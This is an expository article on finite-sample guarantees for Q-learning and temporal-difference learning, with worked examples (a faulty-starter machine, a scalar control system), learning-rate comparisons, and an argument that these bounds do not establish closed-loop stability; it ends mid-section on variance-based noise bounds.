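# Finite-sample guarantees for Q-learning and temporal-difference methods, and why they do not establish closed-loop stability

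## Decision processes, learning rules and two meanings of stability

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. The program observes the state of a system, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. Q-learning and temporal-difference learning are among the field's oldest algorithms, and many later methods build on them. Statisticians who study these algorithms prove finite-sample guarantees, which bound how much data an algorithm needs before its estimates of future reward are accurate. Control engineers, who design the rules that steer aircraft, reactors and motors, want to know whether a system settles where it should once a decision rule is controlling it. Both groups use the word "stability" but mean different things by it.

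### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of S states, A actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′|s,a) of then moving to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 by convention.

A policy π is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Its quality is its discounted return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If each reward is at most 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1−γ). This bound is also the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter, and equals 100 at γ = 0.99. Control engineers usually minimise a stage cost ℓ, the cost of one step, which is the same as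 maximising return with reward −ℓ.

Most of the theory concerns two functions. The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted return from state s under policy π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. V* and Q* are the largest values that any policy can achieve, and a single policy achieves them in every state. An agent that has Q* can act optimally without knowing the transition probabilities by choosing the action with the largest Q*(s,a) in each state s.

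A machine with a faulty starter is either on or off, and at each step an operator waits or presses the starter button. Waiting while the machine is on gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. Pressing the button starts the machine with probability 1/4 if it is off and switches it off if it is on. The discount factor γ is 0.8, so the effective horizon is 5. The best policy is to press when the machine is off and wait when it is on, so Q*(on, wait) = 1/(1−0.8) = 5. The value v of the off state solves v = 0.8(¼·5 + ¾·v), so v = 2.5. Waiting while the machine is off and pressing while it is on both give no reward and leave it off, so each is worth 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.

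These numbers satisfy the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q*(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. The right-hand side makes sense for any table of numbers Q, right or wrong. Call the result TQ. The map T is the Bellman optimality operator, and Q* is its only fixed point, the one table that T leaves unchanged. Applying T repeatedly to a table of zeros gives the following for the machine.

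| State, action | Next state | Q* | Start | After one application | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, wait | on | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| off, press | on with probability 1/4 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| off, wait | off | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on, press | off | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest error | | | 5 | 4 | 3.2 |

The sup-norm error, which is the largest error over all entries, is multiplied by 0.8 each time. A similar bound holds in general. If two tables differ by at most d in every entry, their best entries in any given state also differ by at most d. The operator averages those best entries over the possible next states, which cannot enlarge the difference, and multiplies by γ. The rewards are the same for both tables and cancel, so the new tables differ by at most γd. If one of the tables is Q*, which the operator leaves unchanged, then each application reduces the other table's sup-norm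 error to at most γ times its previous value.

Mathematicians call such a map a contraction. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* to show that (1/(1−γ))·ln(initial error/ε) applications of the map reduce the error to ε, however many states there are. For the machine and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 24 applications, although 21 are enough.

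### Learning from samples

The calculation above used the probability 1/4. An operator who does not know this probability can still press the button and see what happens. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro gave a general method for this situation, called stochastic approximation. To solve F(x) = x with only noisy evaluations of F, the method moves x a small fraction η of the way towards each noisy value as it arrives. The fraction η is the learning rate. Temporal-difference (TD) learning and Q-learning both use this method.

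TD learning estimates the value of a fixed policy. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, it makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The bracket is the temporal difference, the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one that uses the reward just received. Q-learning applies the same idea to the optimal policy:

Q(s,a) ← (1−η)Q(s,a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)],

again with the maximum over a′. If each state has only one action, Q-learning reduces to TD learning.

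One reason to learn Q* instead of V* is that a single observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for Q*, because the maximum is inside the average over next states. The Bellman equation for V* has the maximum outside the average, so a single observed next state gives no such estimate. The convergence proof in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) relies partly on this difference.

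An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. Even if the machine's table is already exactly right, a press while the machine is off yields a target of 0.8 × 5 = 4 if it starts and 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 if it does not. The average target is 2.5, the correct value, but no single press produces it. With η = 0.1, one press moves the entry to either 2.65 or 2.45. The entry keeps fluctuating under a constant learning rate, while a shrinking rate lets the fluctuations die out but slows progress when the estimates are still far off.

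If the estimates start between 0 and 1/(1−γ) and η is at most 1, the update keeps them in that range. This is because each new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and a target, and the target is at most 1 + γ/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ).

The transitions can come from two kinds of source. The first is a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair. With it, an algorithm can run synchronously, using SA transitions per iteration to update all SA entries. Chen and colleagues treat this case first because it separates the difficulty of learning from the difficulty of reaching informative states.

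A real plant usually provides only a single trajectory. A behaviour policy, which may differ from the policy being learned, chooses the actions, and the algorithm runs asynchronously, updating only the pair just visited. The data therefore depend on the behaviour policy. If the machine starts on and the operator always waits, only one of the four pairs is ever visited. An operator who flips a fair coin at each step visits all four, but the machine is on only a fifth of the time in the long run, so each action in the off state occurs four times as often as each action in the on state. These long-run frequencies form the stationary distribution, which one further step leaves unchanged. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the probabilities of later events almost stop depending on where the trajectory started. Chen and colleagues require the probability of any event to be within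 1/4 of its long-run value, and the machine's state under the coin-flip policy meets this threshold in two steps.

### What convergence in the limit guarantees

The first theorems about Q-learning concern unlimited data. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the estimates converge to Q* with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, a table holds one entry per state-action pair, and the learning rates satisfy two conditions. For each pair, the rates over successive visits must sum to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum. Chi (2023) describes the first condition as keeping the rates from being too small and the second as keeping them from being too large, in the lecture slides *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. The rate 1/n at the nth visit meets both. The conditions also imply that every action is tried infinitely often in every state. Watkins and Dayan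 concede that this may look strong, but no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy with less.

Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning converges turns the record of experience into a card game. Each past transition goes on a card, and the cards are stacked in order of time, with the latest on top and a card holding the initial estimates at the bottom. To take action a in state s, a player finds the first card from the top for that state and action, then tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability η, the learning rate used for that transition. If the coin lands heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there and continues with only the cards below. If it lands tails, the player discards the card and looks further down. The coin toss reproduces the weights η and 1−η in the Q-learning update, so the current estimates are exactly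 the optimal action values of the card game. As the deck grows, the conditions on the learning rates make the game's transition probabilities and rewards converge to the real ones, so its optimal action values also converge to the real ones.

The trick is ingenious but works only for Q-learning. Jaakkola and colleagues instead extended a general theorem of stochastic approximation to prove that Q-learning and TD(λ) converge. TD(λ) is a version of TD learning that blends predictions over several lengths of look-ahead. Tsitsiklis (1994) explains in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* that the existing theory did not directly apply because its classical proofs use a smooth measure of distance, such as Euclidean distance, while the Bellman operator for discounted problems is a contraction only in the sup norm. Tsitsiklis's proof allows unbounded random costs with finite variance,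 and the choice of the next action can depend on everything seen so far.

That proof works in stages. If no entry is wrong by more than D from some time on, then the noise averages out, the contraction takes effect, and from some later time on no entry is wrong by more than a fixed fraction of D. Repeating this step drives the error to zero. But the proof shows only that each later time exists, so this kind of theorem does not bound how long learning takes.

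*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof, written in Lean, that Q-learning converges along a single trajectory. Zhang formalized the proof partly because published convergence proofs in this field have contained serious errors. The theorem assumes a fixed behaviour policy under which every state-action pair can be reached from every other and returns to a pair follow no fixed cycle. The coin-flipped machine meets these conditions. The learning rate at step t is 1/(t+2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1, a range Zhang attributes to the method of proof. To get around the sup-norm difficulty, Zhang measures error in a smooth norm close enough to the sup norm that the contraction still holds. The work also covers TD learning in which the value estimate is a weighted sum of state features, but it does not yet include rates of convergence.

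An example in Chi's slides shows how much room that leaves. It has one state, one action and a reward of 1 at every step, so there is no randomness, and Q* is 1/(1−γ). With the learning rate 1/t, which satisfies both conditions of the 1992 theorem, update t multiplies the error by 1 − (1−γ)/t. Halving the initial error takes a little over 500 updates at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it takes about 7 × 10²⁹, so the convergence that the theorem guarantees is too slow to be useful in practice. Applying the full Bellman operator at each update (η = 1) would halve the error in 69 updates at the same γ.

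### Sample complexity

Finite-sample theory replaces convergence in the limit with bounds on sample complexity, the number of observed transitions that suffices for an algorithm to reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. The failure probability δ is unavoidable because even a good algorithm can receive unrepresentative data. A useful bound also shows how the sample complexity grows with S, A, the effective horizon and 1/ε, which the limit theorems hold fixed.

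An error bound may apply to the sup-norm error of the estimated table or to the return lost by acting on that table, and the second can be much larger. In the machine example, suppose the true values for the off state are 2.5 for pressing and 2 for waiting, while the estimates are 2.2 and 2.3. Both estimates are wrong by only 0.3, but an operator who follows them waits, the machine never starts, and the value of the off state drops from 2.5 to 0. In general, acting on a table with sup-norm error ε loses at most 2ε per decision, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most 2ε/(1−γ), which is 3 here. An error below 0.25 would have caused no loss, because it could not have reversed the order of the two actions.

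### Stability of the closed loop

None of these definitions mentions where the state goes. For that, take a system whose state is a single number x, the deviation from some target, with

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t),

where u is the input. Left alone, any deviation doubles at every step. A policy u = −kx turns this into x(t+1) = (2−k)x(t). The system together with the policy that chooses its inputs is the closed loop, and its behaviour can be quite unlike that of the system alone.

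With k = 1.5, the deviation halves at every step. The target x = 0 is asymptotically stable, which means that states that start near it stay near it and converge to it. The definition requires both because a system can eventually return to its target but move dangerously far away first. With k = 0.5, the deviation grows by half at every step, so the closed loop is unstable even though the input always pushes toward the target. In the stable case, x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step. A function that falls like this along every trajectory is called a Lyapunov function, and finding one is the standard way to prove stability.

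Often the most that can be achieved is a weaker property called practical stability, in which the state converges to a small region around the target but not necessarily to the target itself. One reason is that a table with finitely many actions, like the ones above, cannot supply arbitrarily small nonzero inputs. Suppose the policy with k = 1.5 must round its input to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Rounding adds an error of at most 0.05 per step, and since the loop halves deviations, the state ends up within 0.05/(1−0.5) = 0.1 of the target. It need not get any closer than that region. From x = 0.02, for example, the state moves to 0.04, −0.02, −0.04 and back to 0.02, and the cycle repeats. Whether practical stability is good enough depends on the size of the region and on what the system is for.

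In the theory of learning algorithms, "stability" commonly means that the estimates remain bounded. Tsitsiklis's first theorem gives conditions under which this holds with probability 1, and the range from 0 to 1/(1−γ) derived earlier is a simpler example of such a bound. These bounds do not restrict the physical state. For example, suppose the scalar system receives a reward of 1 whenever |x| is at most 1 and 0 otherwise, and starts at x = 0.5 under the unstable policy k = 0.5. The state passes through 0.75 and 1.125 and grows without limit, but the discounted return at γ = 0.8 is only 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, which can be estimated. From here on, "stability" refers to the state of the closed loop, and "bounded" describes estimates that do not grow without limit.

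## Q-learning in phases: the first finite-sample bound

In *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms* (1998), Kearns and Singh derived the first bounds on how much data Q-learning needs. They wanted to settle an argument between supporters of direct and indirect methods, neither of whom had bounds to support their claims. Direct methods such as Q-learning learn action values without estimating transition probabilities, while indirect or model-based methods estimate the probabilities and compute a policy from them. Supporters of direct methods held that learning an accurate model takes much more data than learning a good policy. Supporters of indirect methods replied that a program can do any amount of computation on a stored model and can reuse the model when the rewards change.

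### One sampler, two algorithms

The limit theorems require a behaviour policy that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Kearns and Singh objected that this requirement conflates the quality of the exploration with the quality of the learning algorithm. To separate the two, they introduced an idealised sampler called the parallel sampling oracle, PS(M). Each call returns a random next state for every state-action pair of the process M. This is equivalent to querying a generative model once per pair, so each call counts as SA transitions, which usually do not form a trajectory.

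Phased Q-learning starts from a table of zeros. In each phase it makes m new calls to the oracle and replaces every entry by

Q̂(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ · (1/m) Σ V̂(s′ₖ),

where s′₁, …, s′ₘ are the next states observed for that pair and V̂(s′) is the largest entry for state s′ in the table from the previous phase. Unlike ordinary Q-learning, the phased version averages first and then discards the old entry, so it has no learning rate.

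For the machine with the faulty starter, the first phase matches one exact application of the Bellman operator, because the initial values are all zero. Suppose m is 8 and three of the eight presses in the second phase start the machine. The entry for pressing while the machine is off then becomes 0.8 × 3/8 = 0.3, whereas the exact Bellman operator gives 0.2.

The model-based algorithm makes all its m calls at the start. It estimates each probability P(s′|s,a) by the fraction of the m samples that landed in s′, then repeatedly applies the estimated model's Bellman operator. Over L phases, phased Q-learning uses L·m·SA transitions, while the model-based algorithm uses m·SA.

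Kearns and Singh's Theorem 1 concerns the policy that is greedy with respect to the final table, meaning that it picks the action with the largest entry in each state. With probability at least 1−δ, its return is within ε of the optimum if the number of calls to the oracle is of the order of

- (log(1/ε)/ε²) · (log(S/δ) + log log(1/ε)) for phased Q-learning,
- (1/ε²) · (log(S/δ) + log log(1/ε)) for the model-based algorithm.

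The extra log(1/ε) in the bound for phased Q-learning is the number of phases, each of which needs new data. The double logarithm comes from requiring the estimates to be accurate in all phases at once. With ε, δ and the number of actions fixed, both algorithms need about S log S transitions. Kearns and Singh concluded that neither approach has a significant advantage in data or memory.

### Why the errors do not pile up

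The original paper only sketches the proof. Kakade (2003) wrote out a close variant in full in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*. The proof compares the learned table with the one that exact value iteration, which repeatedly applies the true Bellman operator, would have produced from the same all-zero table.

Suppose m is large enough that, for every pair and in every phase, the sample average of V̂ is within τ of its true expectation. Let Δ be the largest gap between the learned table and the exact one at the end of some phase. In the next phase the sample average adds an error of at most τ, and the values being averaged are already off by at most Δ. The update multiplies both by γ, so

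Δ(next) ≤ γτ + γΔ.

The gap starts at zero and is then at most γτ, γτ + γ²τ, and so on. For any number of phases, it is at most γτ/(1−γ), which is 9τ at γ = 0.9.

Exact value iteration also stops short of Q*. After L applications its error is at most γ^L/(1−γ), because the zero table can be wrong by as much as 1/(1−γ) at the start. Kearns and Singh give this term as γ^L alone, which is too small in general: the starter machine's zero table is wrong by 5, not by 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning*, keep the factor in the corresponding lemma. With it, the sup-norm error of the learned table is at most

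(γτ + γ^L)/(1−γ).

The first step is valid because each phase draws new samples. The table V̂ is random but depends only on earlier phases, so the new samples are independent of it and standard results on averages apply. The model-based algorithm reuses one batch, so its later tables depend on the same samples that it averages over. Kearns and Singh avoid this problem by requiring the averages to be accurate only for the tables of exact value iteration. The algorithm never computes those tables, but they do not depend on the data, and the same recurrence follows.

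If the table's error is at most e, the greedy policy's loss of return is at most 2e/(1−γ), as stated earlier. Singh and Yee (1994) prove this in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* by considering the state where the greedy policy loses most, by an amount D. The action it picks there loses at most 2e, and from the next state onwards the policy loses at most D, discounted by γ. Hence D ≤ 2e + γD, which rearranges to the bound. For phased Q-learning, combining this with the bound on the table's error gives a loss of at most 2(γτ + γ^L)/(1−γ)².

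### The dependence on the discount factor

Theorem 1 contains no γ. As Kakade points out, Kearns and Singh treated it as a constant, which hides most of the sample requirement when the effective horizon is long. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, recovers the dependence on γ. If m independent quantities lie in an interval of length R, their average differs from its expectation by more than τ with probability at most 2·exp(−2mτ²/R²). Here the quantities are estimated values between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so R = 1/(1−γ).

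Let the sampling error and the unfinished iteration each account for half of the permitted loss ε. This requires τ = ε(1−γ)²/(4γ) and γ^L ≤ ε(1−γ)²/4. There are SAL averages, one for each pair in each phase, and the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of their individual chances. Setting this sum to δ gives

m = 8γ² · ln(2SAL/δ) / ((1−γ)⁶ε²), with L at most about ln(4/(ε(1−γ)²))/(1−γ).

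The total L·m·SA is therefore of order SA/((1−γ)⁷ε²), ignoring logarithms. The range of the values, the accumulation of errors across phases and the conversion into policy loss each contribute a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is squared in Hoeffding's inequality, giving six of the seven powers. The seventh comes from the number of phases.

Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2018) arrive at the same exponent in *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process*, and note that the original paper does not state one. Their comparison table also multiplies the bound by a constant for ergodicity, roughly how evenly a process visits its states. The derivation with the parallel sampling oracle does not need this constant, because the oracle samples every state-action pair the same number of times. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that this older style of argument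 gives (1−γ)^−6 for the model-based algorithm, one power of 1/(1−γ) less, because that algorithm does not resample in each phase.

Some of the seven powers are artifacts of the proof. Kakade removed the conversion loss by letting the policy change with time. In a task of T steps, the table from the last phase chooses the first action, the table from the phase before it chooses the second, and so on. Each table is then used when the number of steps remaining is exactly the number it was computed for, which removes two powers. For the easier goal of estimating Q*, the crude count gives five powers. Li, Cai and colleagues reduce this to four for ordinary synchronous Q-learning in *Tightening the Dependence on Horizon in the Sample Complexity of Q-Learning*.

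Kearns and Singh also remark that their results extend to ordinary Q-learning with the learning rate 1/n at the nth visit, but the bound on the table's error cannot carry over at the same rate. In Chi's example with one state and one action, the error after t updates shrinks only like t^−(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, reducing the error to ε therefore takes on the order of ε^−10 updates, compared with about ε^−2 for the phased algorithm.

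### One case in numbers

In an example with γ = 0.9, 100 states, 4 actions and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the policy's permitted loss is ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible return of 10.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted error of the table | ε(1−γ)/2 | 0.05 |
| Phases L | 0.9^L/0.1 ≤ 0.025 | 57 |
| Permitted sampling error τ | 0.025 × 0.1/0.9 | 0.0028 |
| Samples per pair per phase m | 6.48 × 10⁶ × ln(912,000) | 8.9 × 10⁷ |
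| Total transitions | 57 × 400 × m | 2.0 × 10¹² |

Without the factor 1/(1−γ) in the initial error, the calculation would give only 36 phases. After 36 phases, exact value iteration can still be off by 0.23, more than four times the total permitted error. With the same settings, the model-based algorithm uses 3.6 × 10¹⁰ transitions, because it draws one batch instead of 57.

A simulator that produces a million transitions per second would take a little over three weeks to generate the 2 × 10¹² transitions, and a physical plant that produces one per second would take about 64,000 years. At γ = 0.99 the total rises to about 5 × 10¹⁹. If the permitted loss also rises to 10, which keeps it at a tenth of the maximum, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁷.

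The figure is a guarantee for every process of this size, and it requires no knowledge of the transition probabilities. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which values vary as widely as their range allows, sampling errors all push in the same direction, and the greedy policy makes the most harmful mistake the table permits at every step. Real problems rarely meet all these conditions, so a practitioner who stops much earlier may well have a good policy, but without this guarantee.

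Singh and Yee describe a check that adapts to the problem. We cannot measure a table's error directly because Q* is unknown, but if one application of the Bellman operator changes no entry by more than d, the error is at most d/(1−γ). In the case above, a largest change of 0.005 would be enough. With a simulator, a practitioner can estimate d from samples for the learned table instead of relying on a bound for the worst process.

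Neither the bound nor the check establishes whether the policy completes its task. Singh and Yee warn that a policy with a small loss of discounted payoff may still be far from succeeding at a task. Suppose that in the case above the only reward is 1 per step after the system reaches a goal. From a state 22 steps away, going straight to the goal is worth 10 × 0.9²² = 0.98, and never going there is worth 0. The difference is below the permitted loss of 1, so a policy that never reaches the goal from that state can still satisfy the guarantee.

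### A poor model that yields a good policy

The most surprising consequence of Theorem 1 is that the model-based algorithm can compute a near-optimal policy from an inaccurate model. With ε and δ fixed, it draws only about log S samples per state-action pair, so at most that many of the S estimated probabilities for a pair are nonzero. Kearns and Singh call such a model "a terrible approximation" to the true probabilities. This result weakens the case for direct methods, which was based on the assumption that a model must be accurate to be useful. Having so few nonzero probabilities also reduces the memory needed for the model from the order of S² to S log S.

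Suppose an action leads to any of a million states with equal probability, and the algorithm draws 1,000 samples. A model estimated from these samples gives probability zero to at least 999,000 possible states. But planning requires only the average value of the next state. If values lie between 0 and 10, the average over 1,000 samples has a standard error of at most 0.16, regardless of the number of possible next states.

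Chen and colleagues give an exact expression for this when the policy π is fixed. If P is the true transition matrix under π, P̂ the estimated one and I the identity matrix, the error in the values computed from the model is

γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P̂ − P)V^π.

Errors in the model affect the estimated value only through (P̂ − P)V^π, the error in the predicted average of the next value, so errors in individual probabilities that cancel in this average have no effect. The inverse matrix magnifies this error by a factor of at most 1/(1−γ).

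With the crude constants, however, the sparse regime begins only when the number of states exceeds the number of samples per pair, which would take hundreds of millions of states. In the worked case, each pair receives 89 million samples for 100 possible next states, so the model estimates every probability with a standard error below 0.0001. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019) lowered this threshold by proving that a near-optimal policy can come from fewer samples than the model has entries once S is above roughly 1/((1−γ)³ε²). Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 states at γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, compared with a million for the older bound.

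Kearns and Singh show that a sparse model can also serve several reward functions if they are fixed before the data arrive, with the amount of data growing by a factor logarithmic in their number. Kakade explains why the saving in data can disappear when the data influence what is planned for. Some exploration algorithms plan only over the states they have visited often enough, and the data determine which states those are. Guarding against all 2^S possible sets of states requires about S times as much data, because the logarithm of 2^S is proportional to S, and this removes the saving from using a sparse model.

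Another limitation is that samples can miss rare events. A transition with probability 1/10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. If values lie between 0 and 10, leaving it out changes the average next value by at most 0.001. The transition can therefore be ignored when bounding return, but not when checking whether the system can ever leave a safe region.

### Data from an exploration policy

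Real systems do not provide PS(M), so Kearns and Singh sketch how to simulate one call with data from a fixed exploration policy that keeps returning to the states it can reach. Let T be the policy's mixing time, measured with a threshold much stricter than 1/4, and let ρ be the long-run frequency of the least visited state-action pair. Observations taken T steps apart are almost independent, and each has a probability of about ρ or more of showing any particular pair. Once every pair has appeared, the data contain the equivalent of one call. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in T/ρ, so the bounds of Theorem 1 grow by a factor polynomial in T/ρ.

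In the starter machine under the coin-flip policy, the two pairs in the on state are visited least, each with frequency 0.1. After five steps, the probability that the machine is on is within 0.006 of its long-run value of 0.2, whatever the starting state. An operator who records every fifth transition has about a 1% chance of missing a given one of these two pairs in 44 records. Imitating a single call, which supplies four transitions, can thus take 220 steps. The method discards four of every five transitions, which modern single-trajectory bounds do not require. Kakade adds that the method requires a fixed exploration policy. An algorithm that adapts its exploration to past observations can create dependence over arbitrarily long stretches, and then no spacing makes the observations nearly independent.

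If the exploration policy never tries some pair, ρ is zero and the bound is infinite. Kearns and Singh therefore delete every pair whose long-run frequency is below a chosen threshold α and learn the best policy for the remaining process. The factor becomes polynomial in T/α. As more data arrive, α can shrink, and the reduced process approaches the full one.

At any fixed α, the guarantee compares the learned policy only with policies that use the remaining pairs. Suppose the operator presses the button on 1% of steps, whether the machine is on or off. The machine is still on a fifth of the time in the long run, so pressing while it is off has frequency 0.008. A threshold of 0.01 deletes that pair, along with pressing while the machine is on. Waiting is then the only action left, so it is optimal for the reduced process. In the real process, a machine that is off stays off under a policy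 of always waiting, and its value is 0 instead of 2.5. The same can happen on a plant that an existing controller holds close to its target. The deletion removes rarely visited pairs, including those far from the target, where a new policy would have to bring the system back.

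## Temporal-difference learning: learning rates, noise and the final error

Unlike phased Q-learning, ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning keeps part of the old estimate at each update, so its accuracy depends on the learning rate, which sets how fast new samples replace old information. Chen and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the policy π is fixed, a table holds one value per state, and a generative model supplies one next state for every state at each iteration, so each iteration uses S transitions. Because the update takes no maximum over actions, it is linear in the old estimates, and the final error splits exactly into two parts.

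### The two parts of the error

Let V_t be the table after t iterations, r the rewards under π, and P the matrix of transition probabilities under π. The matrix P_t records the samples from iteration t. Each of its rows has a single 1, in the column of the next state that the simulator returned. The update for all states at once is

V_t = (1−η_t)V_{t−1} + η_t(r + γP_t V_{t−1}).

Subtracting the Bellman equation V^π = r + γPV^π gives a recursion for the error Δ_t = V_t − V^π:

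Δ_t = M_t Δ_{t−1} + γη_t(P_t − P)V_{t−1}, where M_t = I − η_t(I − γP).

The first term is the error that an exact update would leave. The second is noise, the gap between the value of the sampled next state and the average value over next states. Given everything that happened earlier, its expectation is zero. Applying the recursion T times gives

Δ_T = M_T⋯M_1 Δ_0 + Σ γη_k M_T⋯M_{k+1}(P_k − P)V_{k−1},

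where the sum runs over the iterations k from 1 to T.

Every M_t has nonnegative entries, and each of its rows adds up to 1 − η_t(1−γ). Each iteration therefore multiplies the initial error by at most this factor. If the error is the same in every state, it shrinks by exactly this factor, because averaging a constant over next states leaves it unchanged. The factor depends only on γ and the learning rate, so it is the same whether the policy steers a plant to its target or drives it away.

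### How fast the initial error shrinks

With the learning rate 1/t, the product of these factors decays like t^−(1−γ). Halving the error again multiplies the number of iterations by 2^(1/(1−γ)), which is 1,024 at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. In Chi's one-state example with γ = 0.9, the error takes about 540,000 updates to halve twice.

A learning rate of 1/t makes the estimate a plain average of all targets so far. This suits a fixed quantity, but each TD target contains an earlier estimate. The average gives the first targets, which contain the worst estimates, as much weight as the latest ones.

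Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour worked out how much data this requires in *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (2003). Their results are for Q-learning, which includes TD learning as the case of one action. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) summarises the bound for the rate 1/t as 2^(1/(1−γ))·SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, omitting logarithms. One of those logarithms belongs in the exponent, because the factor 2^(1/(1−γ)) applies again each time the error is halved. In the one-state example at γ = 0.9, the formula as written gives about 10⁹ updates to reduce an error of 10 to 0.1, but the true number is about 5 × 10¹⁹.

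Even-Dar and Mansour also analysed polynomial rates 1/t^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1, which remove the exponential. The number of samples is then of order SA times

(1/((1−γ)⁴ε²))^(1/ω) + (1/(1−γ))^(1/(1−ω)).

The first term is the time needed to average out the noise. With learning rate t^−ω, an estimate averages over roughly the last t^ω targets rather than all t. The second term is the time needed for the effect of the starting values to fade, which requires the sum of the learning rates to exceed the effective horizon. After t iterations this sum is about t^(1−ω)/(1−ω). A larger ω reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting ω = 4/5 gives the best dependence on the effective horizon, and the bound becomes SA/((1−γ)⁵ε^2.5), whereas the time for ordinary averaging would grow only as ε^−2.

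The rescaled linear rate 1/(1+(1−γ)t) avoids both problems. Its shrinking factor at iteration i is

1 − (1−γ)/(1+(1−γ)i) = (1+(1−γ)(i−1))/(1+(1−γ)i).

In the product over iterations, each numerator cancels the previous denominator, leaving 1/(1+(1−γ)t). The error therefore halves after one effective horizon. The learning rate also still falls like 1/t, which averages out noise efficiently. Li and colleagues report that Martin Wainwright's 2019 analysis of this learning rate restored the ε^−2 dependence.

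The following table gives the number of updates that halve an initial error, equal in all states, when there is no noise.

| Learning rate at update t | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | about 530 | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| 1/t^0.8 | 58 | about 700,000 |
| 0.1 throughout | 69 | 693 |
| 1/(1+(1−γ)t) | 10 | 100 |

A similar rule holds beyond TD learning. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) covers any contraction that an algorithm can evaluate only with independent noise. For learning rates of the form α/(t+h), its bound on the mean squared error falls like 1/t only if α exceeds a threshold, which for TD learning is at least the effective horizon. Below the threshold, the bound falls like a power of 1/t whose exponent is proportional to α and can be very small. The plain rate 1/t has α = 1, while the rescaled rate has α = 1/(1−γ). Polynomial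 rates have no such threshold, so they are safer when the contraction factor is unknown, but they give slower convergence.

Their proof uses a Lyapunov function of the estimates, not of a plant's state. The function is a smooth substitute for the squared sup-norm error and serves a similar purpose to the smooth norm in Zhang's proof. It decreases on average at each update until noise offsets the decrease.

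### What a constant rate leaves behind

With a constant learning rate η, the effect of the initial estimate decays geometrically, but noise keeps entering the estimates. Suppose the operator of the starter machine follows the best policy, under which the on state is worth 5 and the off state 2.5. Nothing in the on state is random, so its error is multiplied by 1 − 0.2η at each iteration. The error halves about every 34 iterations at η = 0.1 and every 346 at η = 0.01.

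Even once the value of the on state is correct, the estimate for the off state fluctuates around 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.31 at η = 0.1 and 0.097 at η = 0.01. Reducing η tenfold makes learning ten times slower but reduces the fluctuations only by a factor of about √10. Choosing a constant η therefore means trading final accuracy against the number of iterations.

### Bounding the noise by its range

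With a constant rate η, the noise from iteration k enters the final error with weight at most η(1−η(1−γ))^(T−k). These weights sum to at most 1/(1−γ) and none exceeds η, so their squares sum to at most η/(1−γ). For the initial error to be negligible after T iterations, η must be about log T/((1−γ)T). The squared weights then sum to about 1/((1−γ)²T), ignoring logarithms.

Each noise entry is the difference between two numbers in the range from 0 to 1/(1−γ), so its size is at most 1/(1−γ). The entries from different iterations are not independent, because V_{k−1} depends on earlier samples, but each has expectation zero given the past. A running sum of such terms is a martingale, and the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to martingales. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the sum is unlikely to exceed the square root of the sum of the squared bounds on its terms. Here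 that square root is about

1/((1−γ)²√T).

Chen and colleagues first try this argument. Setting the expression equal to ε gives T of order 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²), which is smaller than the crude count for phased Q-learning by a factor of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

### Saving a factor with the variance

The range is a poor measure of noise when most outcomes lie close together. Freedman's inequality replaces the squared bounds with variances given the past, and adds a smaller term for the largest single step. This improves the result because, in a discounted process, the value of the next state cannot have a variance of 1/(1−γ)² at every step. If it could, Freedman's inequality would again give (1−γ)^−4.

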